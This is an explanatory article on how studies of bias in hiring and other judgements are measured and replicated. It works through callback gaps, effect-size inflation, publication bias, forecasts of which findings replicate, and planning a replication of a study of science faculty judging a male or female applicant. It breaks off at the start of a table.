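# How studies of bias in human judgement are replicated, and what a single study can show

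## How bias in judgement is measured and what counts as a replication

Bias, in the sense that an experiment can test, is a difference in treatment that a person's perceived group causes when everything else shown to the decision-maker is the same. Researchers look for it in decisions about hiring, lending, grading, medical treatment and criminal sentencing, and it can run against any group. Replication means testing a published claim again on data that the original study did not use. It matters in this field because public argument about bias often relies on one well-known experiment, and a repeat does not always give the same result.

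### One experiment and its numbers

A correspondence study is a field experiment that sends out matched applications differing only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and counts the replies. One of the best known is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent résumés from fictitious applicants in response to more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in the Sunday papers of Boston and Chicago, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the identifying details, used Boston résumés in Chicago and the reverse, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker set. Most employers received two from each set. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily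 Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They collected employers' replies by voicemail.

The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, 2,435 with white-sounding names and 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 235 callbacks (9.65%), and those with Black-sounding names received 157 (6.45%). The callback gap, the difference between the two callback rates, was 3.20 percentage points.

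That figure is an estimate. There is some true gap among employers of this sort, which nobody observes, and another batch of 4,870 résumés would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

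which comes to 0.78 points here. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives the 95% confidence interval, from 1.7 to 4.7 points. Intervals built this way catch the true value in 95% of studies over the long run. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. The estimate sits about 4.1 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.00004. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. All of this treats the callbacks as independent of one another, which they are not quite, since one employer usually judged four résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that the result stays significant when callbacks from the same employer, or to the same first name, move together.

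Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If the true gap is 3.2 points, a study as large as the whole experiment has power of about 98%, but its subgroups have much less. Among women's names sent to sales jobs, the gap was 1.54 points with a p-value of 0.35. This does not establish that there was no bias in sales, because there were only about 500 résumés on each side and the standard error was 1.65 points. The 95% confidence interval, from −1.7 to 4.8, contains both zero and the gap for the full sample. With a true gap of 3.2 points, a sample of that size would reach significance only about half the time. Missing the 0.05 threshold can also mean little when the result is close to it, as with the men's names, where the gap was 3.04 points and the p-value was 0.0513.

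### The same gap on different scales

The gap of 3.2 percentage points can also be expressed as a ratio of 1.50, which most people have heard as "50 percent more callbacks". Another option is a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, r is half the gap divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall callback rate. Here p is 8.05%, so r is 0.016/0.272, or about 0.06. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in callbacks associated with the name, roughly a third of one percent.

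These figures are all correct. The ratio looks large because it divides by a small number, and r looks small because most résumés of either kind got no reply, for reasons unrelated to the name. If we count the résumés that got no callback instead, the ratio shrinks to 1.04 (93.55% for Black names against 90.35% for white names). Bertrand and Mullainathan also described the gap in more practical terms. A white-named applicant had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback and a Black-named applicant about 15, and a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

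When callbacks are counted by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because 83% called nobody. Of the 220 who called someone, 111 favoured the white names, 46 favoured the Black names and 63 treated them alike. Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in their methods review *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, relay the objection that an employer who rejects both applicants should not be counted as fair, because that employer may still have ranked one above the other.

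The choice of scale affects replication because large projects often convert results to the correlation coefficient, r, to compare unlike studies. On that scale, the effect in a field experiment with a rare outcome will nearly always look small, however much the gap matters to someone looking for work.

### Bias and disparity

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. For example, the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) reports that US unemployment in 2002 was 10.3% among Black workers and 5.1% among white workers. Biased callbacks could account for some of that difference. Comparing the callback ratio of 1.5 with the unemployment ratio of 2 does not show how much, because schooling, location, personal contacts and many other factors also affect unemployment.

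Disparity can arise with no bias at the point of decision. A 1986 federal law set the same five-year minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. In 2000, 85% of the people sentenced for crack were Black, compared with 31% of those sentenced for powder. A judge who applied that law identically to every defendant would show no bias in the sense used above but would still produce a large racial difference in sentences. The National Research Council's panel defined discrimination more broadly, to include treatment based on inadequately justified factors other than race that disadvantages a racial group. An experiment with matched defendants can't determine whether the crack law fits that definition.

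### Four designs

A correspondence study gives strong evidence about cause because researchers assign names to résumés at random and employers don't know they are being studied. The same résumé goes out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. Older audit studies, which sent trained pairs of actors to interviews, gave weaker evidence because the actors differed in ways that training couldn't remove and knew the study's purpose.

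Correspondence studies have a narrow scope, though. Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure callbacks but not job offers or wages. They covered only advertised jobs, and most studies of this type are limited to entry-level posts. They varied applicants' names, so the result applies to people with distinctive names, and some employers may not have noticed the name. Bertrand and Duflo add that the method yields an average across employers, whereas real job seekers learn where they are unwelcome and apply elsewhere.

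The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman also raised a subtler difficulty, which Bertrand and Duflo set out. An employer sees part of an applicant's quality on the résumé, guesses the rest, and calls if the total seems likely to clear some bar. Suppose employers think the unseen part has the same average in both groups but is more spread out among white applicants, with a standard deviation of 1.2 against 1. If the résumés are weak, so that an applicant needs unseen quality at least 1.5 units above average, 10.6% of white applicants and 6.7% of Black applicants clear the bar. If the résumés are strong, so that an applicant's unseen quality can be up to 1.5 units below average, the figures are 89.4% and 93.3%, and the gap favours Black applicants instead.

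Bertrand and Duflo call such gaps spurious evidence of discrimination. They would still count as bias under the definition given above, because the group signal changed the treatment. Either way, a repeat study that uses stronger résumés can get a different result even if employers haven't changed. The economist David Neumark showed in 2012 that a study can correct for this problem, under certain assumptions, if it varies the quality of its résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan did so and found a gap of 2.3 points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, a contrast featured in the paper's abstract. By simple arithmetic, however, the difference between the two gaps is 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.6, which is too noisy to support a strong conclusion.

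In a vignette experiment, participants judge a described person whose group the researcher varies at random. Bertrand and Duflo trace the design to a 1968 experiment in which students graded identical essays under a man's or a woman's name, and gave the woman lower marks unless the topic was feminine. A later review of many vignette studies on leadership found no significant average penalty for women, but did find one when the described leader had a masculine style, such as an authoritarian one. Vignette experiments cost little to run, and researchers can change one detail at a time. Their weakness is that participants' judgements have no real consequences, such as whether someone is hired.

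In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 applications to employers in Germany. Eight weeks later, they gave the same employers a vignette survey with profiles they considered nearly identical to those in the applications. The results of the two experiments did not match, and they warned against using vignettes to study hiring. Pickett (2025) replied in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* that the profiles were not nearly identical, since three of the varied characteristics took different values in the two experiments. If so, some of the mismatch may come from the materials, and the comparison is weaker evidence against vignettes as a method than it seemed.

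Reaction-time tasks measure something further from a decision. In the Implicit Association Test, the most widely used, a participant sorts faces and words as fast as possible by responding left or right. In some rounds white faces share a side with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones; in other rounds the pairing is reversed. The score is the difference in average response time between the two pairings, in milliseconds. It indicates how readily a person links a group with a quality, but the task does not involve treating anyone well or badly. A 2009 analysis of 122 research reports found that the score did predict how people treat others, and did so better than their own statements on sensitive subjects such as race. A larger analysis in 2013 found much weaker links. Bertrand and Duflo consider the test too noisy to diagnose an individual but possibly useful for comparing groups.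 Even a perfectly reliable score would not establish how a person treats others, because, as the National Research Council notes, prejudice need not lead to differential treatment.

The last design is the analysis of records such as payrolls, court files and hospital charts. Its strength is that the decisions were real and had consequences. The usual method is a regression, which estimates the difference between groups that remains after allowing for every other recorded characteristic. But the people making the decisions saw things that the records leave out, and if those differ between groups, the remaining difference can look like bias when there was none.

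Adding more controls doesn't reliably help, and it can also hide bias. If minority workers avoid the industries that treat them badly, a comparison within industries may show equal pay. If discrimination kept people out of good schools, a regression that controls for schooling removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers can rarely find a real event that comes close to an experiment. One example is orchestras' switch to auditions behind a screen, which let the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compare how women fared before and after.

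### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Fields have used the words for repeating a study loosely, and the Center for Open Science acknowledged in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "reproducibility projects" were not reproductions, because they collected new data. Under its current definitions, rerunning the résumé experiment's original analysis on the original file of 4,870 résumés, to check the callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45%, is a reproduction. Analysing the same file in another defensible way, perhaps allowing for correlation within employers, is a robustness check. Sending out new résumés is an attempted replication.

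A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports results from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested published work from across the social sciences. Of 143 papers, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. In the robustness part, independent analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. Replication with new data succeeded for about half the papers tested. The choice of analysis alone can change the conclusion. FORRT's online handbook chapter *Understanding Reproductions and Replications* describes a case in which 29 teams received the same football records and were asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams reported a significant effect in that direction and nine did not.

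Replications also vary in how closely they follow the original. A close replication keeps the original materials and procedure as far as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a new procedure. In one experiment that might count as a conceptual replication of the résumé study, 6,548 American professors received emails from invented students who wanted to discuss doctoral study. When the students asked to meet in a week, white men got a meeting 26% more often than women and minorities did. When they asked to meet the same day, the difference nearly disappeared.

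Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, doubt that most studies of this sort are replications. They count a study as a replication only if a failure would lower confidence in the original claim as surely as a success would raise it. If the professors had shown no difference, few people would have concluded that Boston employers in 2001 were even-handed. By that standard, the email experiment is not a replication but a test of how far the idea generalises. The standard is demanding, but it stops people from supporting a claim with studies that could never have counted against it.

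Even the closest replication differs from its original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the report on SCORE's replications, gives the hypothetical example of repeating a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Using Obama again would copy the procedure exactly, but it might change what the study tests. In 2009 he was the sitting president, a Democrat, newly elected and the first Black president, and the right substitute depends on which of those facts mattered to the original claim.

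An exact repeat of the résumé experiment may also no longer test the same thing. The original study sent most of its applications by fax, in reply to newspaper advertisements. It took names from the birth records of 1974 to 1979 so that Lakisha and Emily would be plausible applicants in their twenties. An employer who sees the same names today may picture women of about fifty.

A failed replication can therefore have several explanations. The original result may have been a fluke, the replication may have missed a real effect through bad luck or error, or a difference between the studies that nobody thought important may have mattered. All three explanations were possible when a later résumé study by David Deming and colleagues did not find the gap, a puzzle that Simonsohn (2016) examined in *Greg vs. Jamal*. A successful replication can also mislead, because two studies can share a flaw.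 If employers were reacting to the social class that a name suggests, a second study with the same names would find the same gap, and researchers would be just as wrong about the reason for it.

With so many readings to choose from, people tend to pick one after they have seen the result. Nosek and Errington warn that a reader can dismiss an unwelcome failure as "not really a replication" and accept a welcome one without scrutiny. The main defence is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan that states the claim, the sample size and the analysis before they collect data. For the résumé experiment, such a plan would have specified whether the test was the overall gap, the gap in sales jobs or the effect of a better résumé. The label alone guarantees little. *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs Could Improve Implementation* points out that people have applied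 it to different documents created at different times, and some of those documents did not register a study at all.

In a registered report, the researchers submit their plan to a journal, which sends it to reviewers and accepts the article before any data exist. Critics have to object to the names or the sample while these can still be changed, and the journal can't reject the paper for finding no gap.

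## What size of effect to expect when a published finding is repeated

A researcher who repeats a published finding should usually expect a smaller effect than the first study reported, even if the first team did everything properly. This is because most published findings come from studies that reached statistical significance, and among studies of the same true effect, those tend to be the ones in which sampling error raised the estimate. In a repeat, sampling error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Statisticians call the resulting drop regression to the mean, and they call the inflation of the first estimate the winner's curse.

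### The arithmetic of selection

In a vignette experiment, 127 participants might rate a job applicant, with about half seeing a man's name on the application and half a woman's. Researchers often report the result as a standardised difference, the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of ratings within a group. If the true standardised difference is 0.2, the name shifts the average rating by a fifth of a standard deviation.

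With two equal groups, the standard error is about 2/√127, or 0.177. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which is about 0.35 here. An estimate equal to the true effect, 0.2, would therefore not be significant. The study's possible estimates form a bell curve centred on 0.2, and about 20% of them lie beyond 0.35, so its power is about 20%.

The average of the estimates beyond the threshold is the true effect plus the standard error times a ratio, which is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold divided by the area under the curve beyond it. Here the true effect is 0.2, the standard error is 0.177, and the threshold is 0.83 standard errors above the true effect, so the average is 0.2 + 0.177 × (0.282/0.202), or about 0.45. A reader who sees only the significant studies will think the effect is more than twice as large as it is, even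 though every study was done correctly and reported in full.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two ways a significant estimate can mislead. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring sign, divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. In a hiring study, a wrong-sign error would mean reporting a preference for women when employers preferred men, or the reverse. Both measures depend only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. For a true difference of 0.2, their values are as follows:

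| Participants | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, among significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.69 | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 127 | 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 785 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.1 | under 0.01% |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it is below about 10%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power, and argues that the winner's curse accounts for a considerable part of the disappointing record of replications.

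Even a study with a large sample can overestimate an effect if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 analysis of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be statistically significant. Earlier research on the sex ratio at birth had mostly found differences of about one point or less. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this design would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way, and on average it would be eight times too large.

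Subgroups of a large study have the same weakness. For women's names in sales jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the standard error was 1.65 points, so only an estimated callback gap of at least 3.2 points could have been significant. If the true gap in sales were 3.2 points, the significant estimates from samples of that size would average 4.5 points. Anyone who searches such a study for the job type with a significant gap will probably find an inflated figure.

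Van Zwet and Cator (2020) also found, in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, that confidence intervals from significant studies contain the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. In the example with 127 participants, they contain it about 87% of the time instead of 95%. A stricter significance threshold, which some researchers have proposed to reduce failed replications, exaggerates significant estimates more because it lowers power. With a threshold of 0.005, the significant estimates in the example would average 0.57.

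In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens (2025) criticizes Gelman and Carlin's measures, calling the idea of a Type S error incoherent because all it does is rule out an effect of exactly zero. Lakens would rather teach researchers to calculate the smallest estimate that could be significant in their study. Gelman replied that the measures were meant to show what happens when people select on significance. Neither disputes that selection inflates estimates. For someone reading a single paper, the smallest significant estimate is the quicker check. In the example it is 0.35, and a reader who doubts that any effect of this kind could be that large has reason to doubt the published figure before seeing a replication.

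Selection also leads researchers to overestimate the chance of replication when they judge it from a significant published effect, as *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) shows. Even if a study with p = 0.05 has estimated the effect exactly right, a second study of the same size has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

### How much effects shrank in large replication projects

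The SCORE programme offers the broadest evidence on what happens in practice. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 274 claims from 164 papers, which 54 journals published between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was of a positive result. The replications were large enough that half of them had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. With each paper counted once, 49.3% of the replications were significant in the original direction, 40.4% showed no significant effect and 9.7% were significant in an opposing pattern. (Significance is one of thirteen criteria that the teams applied, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion.)

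The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation explained (r squared) fell from about 6% to 1%. The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of papers. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 papers were in education, so the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

A rough calculation suggests that the significance filter does not explain all of this shrinkage. The median original study had 206 participants or other units. If the true correlation were 0.10, the significant results from studies of that size would average about 0.18, well short of 0.25. This comparison is crude because it relies on medians, while true effects and sample sizes varied between studies. Still, other causes may have contributed, such as researchers trying several analyses and reporting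 the strongest result, or true effects that differed between the two settings.

The opposing results are also hard to explain by sampling error alone. If the true effect is zero, a replication has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the opposite direction, and if the original direction was right, the chance is even lower. The observed rate of 9.7% is about four times the 2.5% expected with no effect. Some of these cases probably reflect a real reversal of the effect in the new data, or an error in one of the two studies.

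The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that gathered new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those that used existing data sets, such as government statistics. Bias research uses both kinds of data. Going by these figures, an estimate from payroll or court records can be expected to shrink less when the study is repeated than one from an experiment. That does not make the records better evidence of bias, because a second set can leave out the same information as the first.

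In a smaller project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) started from 41 online social science experiments that *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. All used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team repeated 26 of the experiments on the same platform, with samples 3.5 times as large on average. Fourteen of the 26 (54%) gave a significant result in the original direction. The mean standardised difference was 0.253, or 45% of the original 0.563.

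That average combines two very different groups. The effect was 69.5% of its original size where the replication succeeded and 3.2% where it failed. So the project probably separated real but exaggerated effects from findings with little or no effect behind them. Sorting replications by their own significance is another round of selection, which overstates the contrast between the groups, but the distortion should be small with samples this large.

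Holzmeister and colleagues report that earlier projects gave broadly similar figures, with replication effects averaging near half the original size. The average was 49% in psychology, 59% in experimental economics, and 54% for social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The success rates were 36%, 61% and 62%, respectively. The projects chose their studies in different ways and most of them were small, so the differences between their results mean little.

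### Results that never reach print

All of this assumes that significant results are more likely to be published, which researchers have checked directly. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 studies, including the unpublished ones, from TESS, a US programme that peer-reviews proposals for survey experiments and runs the accepted ones on representative samples of American adults. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Every proposal had passed peer review, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why some studies went unpublished.

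Most of the loss therefore happened before any journal editor was involved, mainly because authors thought null results uninteresting, according to the BITSS summary *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. The Stanford Graduate School of Business article *Neil Malhotra* reports that nine of them turned to other experiments, and two eventually published papers that supported their original hypothesis with different evidence. Readers of those two papers would have no way of knowing about the earlier failure.

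EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014) gives publication rates of 20% for null results and about 60% for strong ones. In the example with 127 participants, 20 of every 100 experiments reach significance and 80 do not. At those rates, 12 of the significant results and 16 of the others are published. These 28 published estimates average 0.27, while the true effect is 0.2. Averaging the whole published literature therefore overstates the effect by about a third, and a single significant estimate is typically more than twice the true effect.

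Research on discrimination shows the same pattern. *Closed doors everywhere?* (Auspurg, Schneck and Hinz, 2018) combined 71 trials from audit and correspondence studies of ethnic discrimination in rental housing, run in ten Western countries between 1973 and 2015. Advocacy groups that wanted to document discrimination had run some of the trials, which the researchers thought made publication bias more likely. Selective publication by an organisation hoping to show that discrimination had vanished would instead have pushed the average down.

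Of the 71 trials, 69 pointed to discrimination against the minority group. The average correlation between minority status and a worse response was 0.148 when every trial counted equally and 0.097 when the more precise trials counted for more. If nobody selects results, small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but here they tended to show more discrimination than average. Timing could have explained part of this pattern, since the very large trials were mostly recent and discrimination had fallen over the period. But the pattern remained after Auspurg and colleagues allowed for period, country, ethnic group and method.

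The researchers corrected for the bias with a regression that estimates what a trial with no sampling error would have found. For 2008 to 2014, it put the response rate for minority applicants 6.6 percentage points lower, assuming that 40.1% of majority applicants got a reply. With more control variables, the gap was 8.4 points. For 1970 to 1990, the first method gave a gap of 18.9 points. The same regression implies that a small trial from the recent period, with a standard error of 0.10 on the correlation scale, would on average report about twice the true effect. So the published record exaggerated housing discrimination, but a substantial amount remained after the correction. If a team repeats one of the smaller trials and finds half the original gap, that is roughly the result to expect given the rest of the literature.

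### Forecasts of which findings will replicate

In Holzmeister and colleagues' project, most effects either largely held up or disappeared, so an average of half the original effect size is a poor guide to any one study. Several teams have asked researchers to forecast which findings will hold up, often through prediction markets, in which people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

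Holzmeister and colleagues used a variant called a decision market, in which the prices also determined which studies would be repeated. The 162 traders, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one, received tokens worth $50 to bet on the 41 experiments. The team then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%; the market forecast was 87%), as did four of the bottom 12 (33%; the forecast was 30%). Neither of the two chosen at random replicated. Testing mostly extreme cases makes the forecasters look better than they would on ordinary ones, and 26 studies is a small sample.

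The average survey answer predicted outcomes almost as well as market prices did, with a correlation of 0.476 compared with 0.505. The original p-value was also correlated with the outcome, at −0.40, so results far below the 0.05 threshold replicated more often than those just under it. A p-value can therefore help to rank studies, but people who read it as a probability of replication will be too optimistic.

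Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested well-known findings in social psychology and decision-making. Market participants expected 70% to replicate and survey respondents expected 65%, but 57% did. Forecasts correlated less strongly with outcomes in this study, at 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. The paper also cites a pooled analysis in which earlier markets overestimated the replication rate by an average of 14 percentage points.

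SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers by two methods, one based on markets and surveys and the other on structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares some of these forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The market method classified 73% correctly and the discussion method 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, which is the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that did not, where guessing at random would score 0.5. Expertise may matter less than one would think. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, by Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, found that beginners and experienced forecasters both did somewhat better than chance and that their accuracy did not differ significantly.

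Machines did worse at first. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe three AI systems built for SCORE, none of which could tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. A public contest has since produced better results, reported in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In that second round, 78% of the claims that the programs rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. That gap is close to the one Holzmeister and colleagues' traders achieved.

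The third round tested the programs on 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. Eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, and 61% of claims in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. The programs could still rank claims by how likely they were to replicate, but their most confident forecasts were too high. One likely reason is that they were trained on rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in this one. A program trained on social science in general could make similar errors on studies of bias if those replicate at a different rate.

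### Stating an expected range before the data arrive

A team about to repeat a study can use these figures to write down what it expects to find. Without other information, a reasonable best guess is half the original estimate. A reasonable range for the new estimate runs from 1.96 of the new study's standard errors below zero to 1.96 above the original estimate. This allows for a true effect anywhere from zero to the full original estimate.

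Suppose the published difference is 0.45, from 127 participants, and the new study will have 1,000 participants, giving it a standard error of about 0.063. The best guess for the new result is then 0.22, with a range of −0.12 to 0.57. An estimate below the bottom of such a range is a significant effect in the opposite direction, so SCORE's figures suggest that about one replication in ten would fall below it.

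Halving the published effect is too large a correction for a precise study. If the true effects in an area of research scatter around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the original study has a standard error of s, the best guess at the true effect is the original estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²). Van Zwet and Cator recommend this kind of correction, known as shrinkage. With τ at 0.2, an estimate of 0.45 from 127 participants shrinks to 0.25, whereas the same estimate from 2,000 participants shrinks only to 0.43. τ has to come from earlier research, and if earlier studies average something other than zero, the estimate should shrink towards that average instead.

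Forecasts of whether a finding will replicate can also improve the estimate of its effect size. Holzmeister and colleagues found that successful replications showed about 70% of the original effect and failed ones about 3%. If those figures hold, a finding with an 80% chance of replicating should show about 56% of its original effect on average, and one with a 30% chance about 23%. Because forecasters have tended to be too optimistic, it makes sense to subtract about ten percentage points from their probability first.

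The résumé experiment found a gap of 3.2 points, with a standard error of 0.78. If true gaps in such studies had a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, the shrinkage formula would give a best guess of 3.0 points. The range for a repeat of the same size would be −1.5 to 4.7 points. The team should put both the guess and the range in its preregistered plan. Otherwise, if the repeat found a gap of 1.5 points, one side could claim that the bias had halved and the other that the finding had held up.

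## Settling the claim and rebuilding the original procedure

A team must decide exactly what it is repeating before it can forecast a result. Most articles make several claims and leave out part of the procedure, so a close replication takes a lot of work before anyone collects data. If the team skips that work, critics of the result can always point to some detail that was different.

In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues, 2012), 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics judged a student's application for a job as a laboratory manager. The applications were identical except for the name, which was John for 63 professors and Jennifer for 64. The professors rated John as more competent and more hireable, and offered him more mentoring and a higher salary. The standardised differences ranged from 0.60 for salary to 0.75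 for hireability. About a decade later, Honeycutt, Lewis, Careem and Jussim repeated the experiment three times for *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, a registered report that the journal *Meta-Psychology* accepted in 2025. Their participants favoured Jennifer, though by less than the original professors had favoured John.

### One claim and one test

The original article reports several outcomes that a replicator could test. On scales from 1 to 7, the professors rated John's hireability at about 3.8 and Jennifer's at about 2.9. They offered John an average salary of $30,238 and Jennifer $26,508. But they reported liking Jennifer more, 4.35 to 3.91, a significant difference. Someone who set out to replicate "gender bias" without naming the outcome could have found it in either direction in the original data.

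Moss-Racusin and colleagues also claimed that male and female professors were equally biased, that Jennifer's lower perceived competence explained why professors were less willing to hire her, and that professors who scored higher on a sexism questionnaire rated her lower. A team that tests every claim and decides afterwards which results count has many chances to report a success. With four independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The probability is lower when the outcomes are correlated, as they were here, but it still exceeds 5%.

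The choice is fairly easy here because the original team called hiring its primary outcome. The claim is then that science professors at American research universities rate an application as more hireable when the applicant is named John rather than Jennifer. The test compares the two average hireability ratings. Everything else in the article can go into the plan as secondary.

Some of the secondary claims would need a different design. The claim that male and female professors were equally biased rests partly on comparing how the two groups rated Jennifer. Only 64 people rated her, so the standard error of that standardised difference was at least 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval reached about half a standard deviation either side of the estimate. The original data therefore could not rule out a substantial difference between male and female professors, and testing this claim would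 require far more participants than the main test.

### The population and the features that matter

The next step is to write down whom the claim is about. Moss-Racusin and colleagues recruited from 23 departments at six unnamed universities that the Carnegie classification ranked as large and very active in research. They wrote that the sample was representative enough to generalise from. Jussim objects in *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing* that nobody outside those departments could have taken part, so the sample could represent only them. He is right about the sampling, although the participants' sex and race matched national averages for such faculty.

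A replicator has to choose which population to sample. Going back to the same six universities would test whether the original result was sound, while sampling research universities in general would test the claim as people usually cite it. Honeycutt and colleagues did the latter, using 55 institutions. Such a replication would fail if professors were biased against Jennifer at the six original universities but not elsewhere, and the failure would still count against the general claim.

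The plan also needs to list the features that might produce the effect. One is the quality of the application, which was deliberately middling because people may rely on stereotypes more when the evidence about a person is ambiguous. Jussim complains in *REVERSAL* (2025) that real employers look for the best applicant, not a fairly good one. That limits what we can learn about hiring from the original result, but it is no reason to improve the application in a replication. If a team gave Jennifer an outstanding application and found no bias, a defender of the original could reply that nobody had expected bias against such a strong applicant.

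Other features belong on the list for the same reason. Each professor saw only one applicant, which made the study's purpose harder to guess, and believed that the student would receive the feedback. The salary scale ran from $15,000 to $50,000, but after ten years of inflation those figures no longer cover the same range of real pay. A replicator has to either keep the old numbers, which are now worth less, or update them and depart from the original procedure. Hireability is rated from 1 to 7, which avoids this problem and is another reason to make it the main outcome.

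### Materials and questions for the original authors

Even a published procedure with a long supplement leaves gaps. Honeycutt and colleagues had the original application materials, but they could not tell from the article exactly how the first team had run some of its analyses. They emailed Moss-Racusin, who answered questions and told them, among other things, that each participant had received $25, a payment that neither the article nor its supplement mentions.

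The replicators eventually stopped asking questions because they had so many and expected to become a nuisance. That is understandable, but every unanswered question gives someone a reason to dismiss the result later. It might be better to send one numbered list that states, beside each question, what the team will do if it gets no answer. The original authors can then correct the list in an hour, and the team can continue even if they don't reply.

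It also helps to ask the original authors whether they regard the finished plan as a fair test. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) repeated a 1998 experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, using a protocol that one of them had vetted. An author who has approved a procedure will find it harder to call it inadequate once the results are in. But replicators shouldn't treat approval as a requirement, because an author could then prevent a test by refusing to cooperate.

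### Ambiguities and departures

When the original authors cannot settle a question, a team can choose the most likely version and explain why, or run more than one. Honeycutt and colleagues used two versions of the payment, giving each participant $30 in two of their samples and nothing in the third. They also ran the analyses in every way they thought the original team might have.

Using three samples and several versions of each analysis gives a team more results to pick from, which is the problem that choosing a single test was meant to solve. The team therefore has to state in its plan, in advance, which version counts or how it will combine them. Here the registered plan included a fourth study, a meta-analysis that pooled the three experiments.

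A simple table can record the known departures, together with the evidence that would show whether each one mattered. For this replication it might have looked like this:

| Feature | Original | Replication | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
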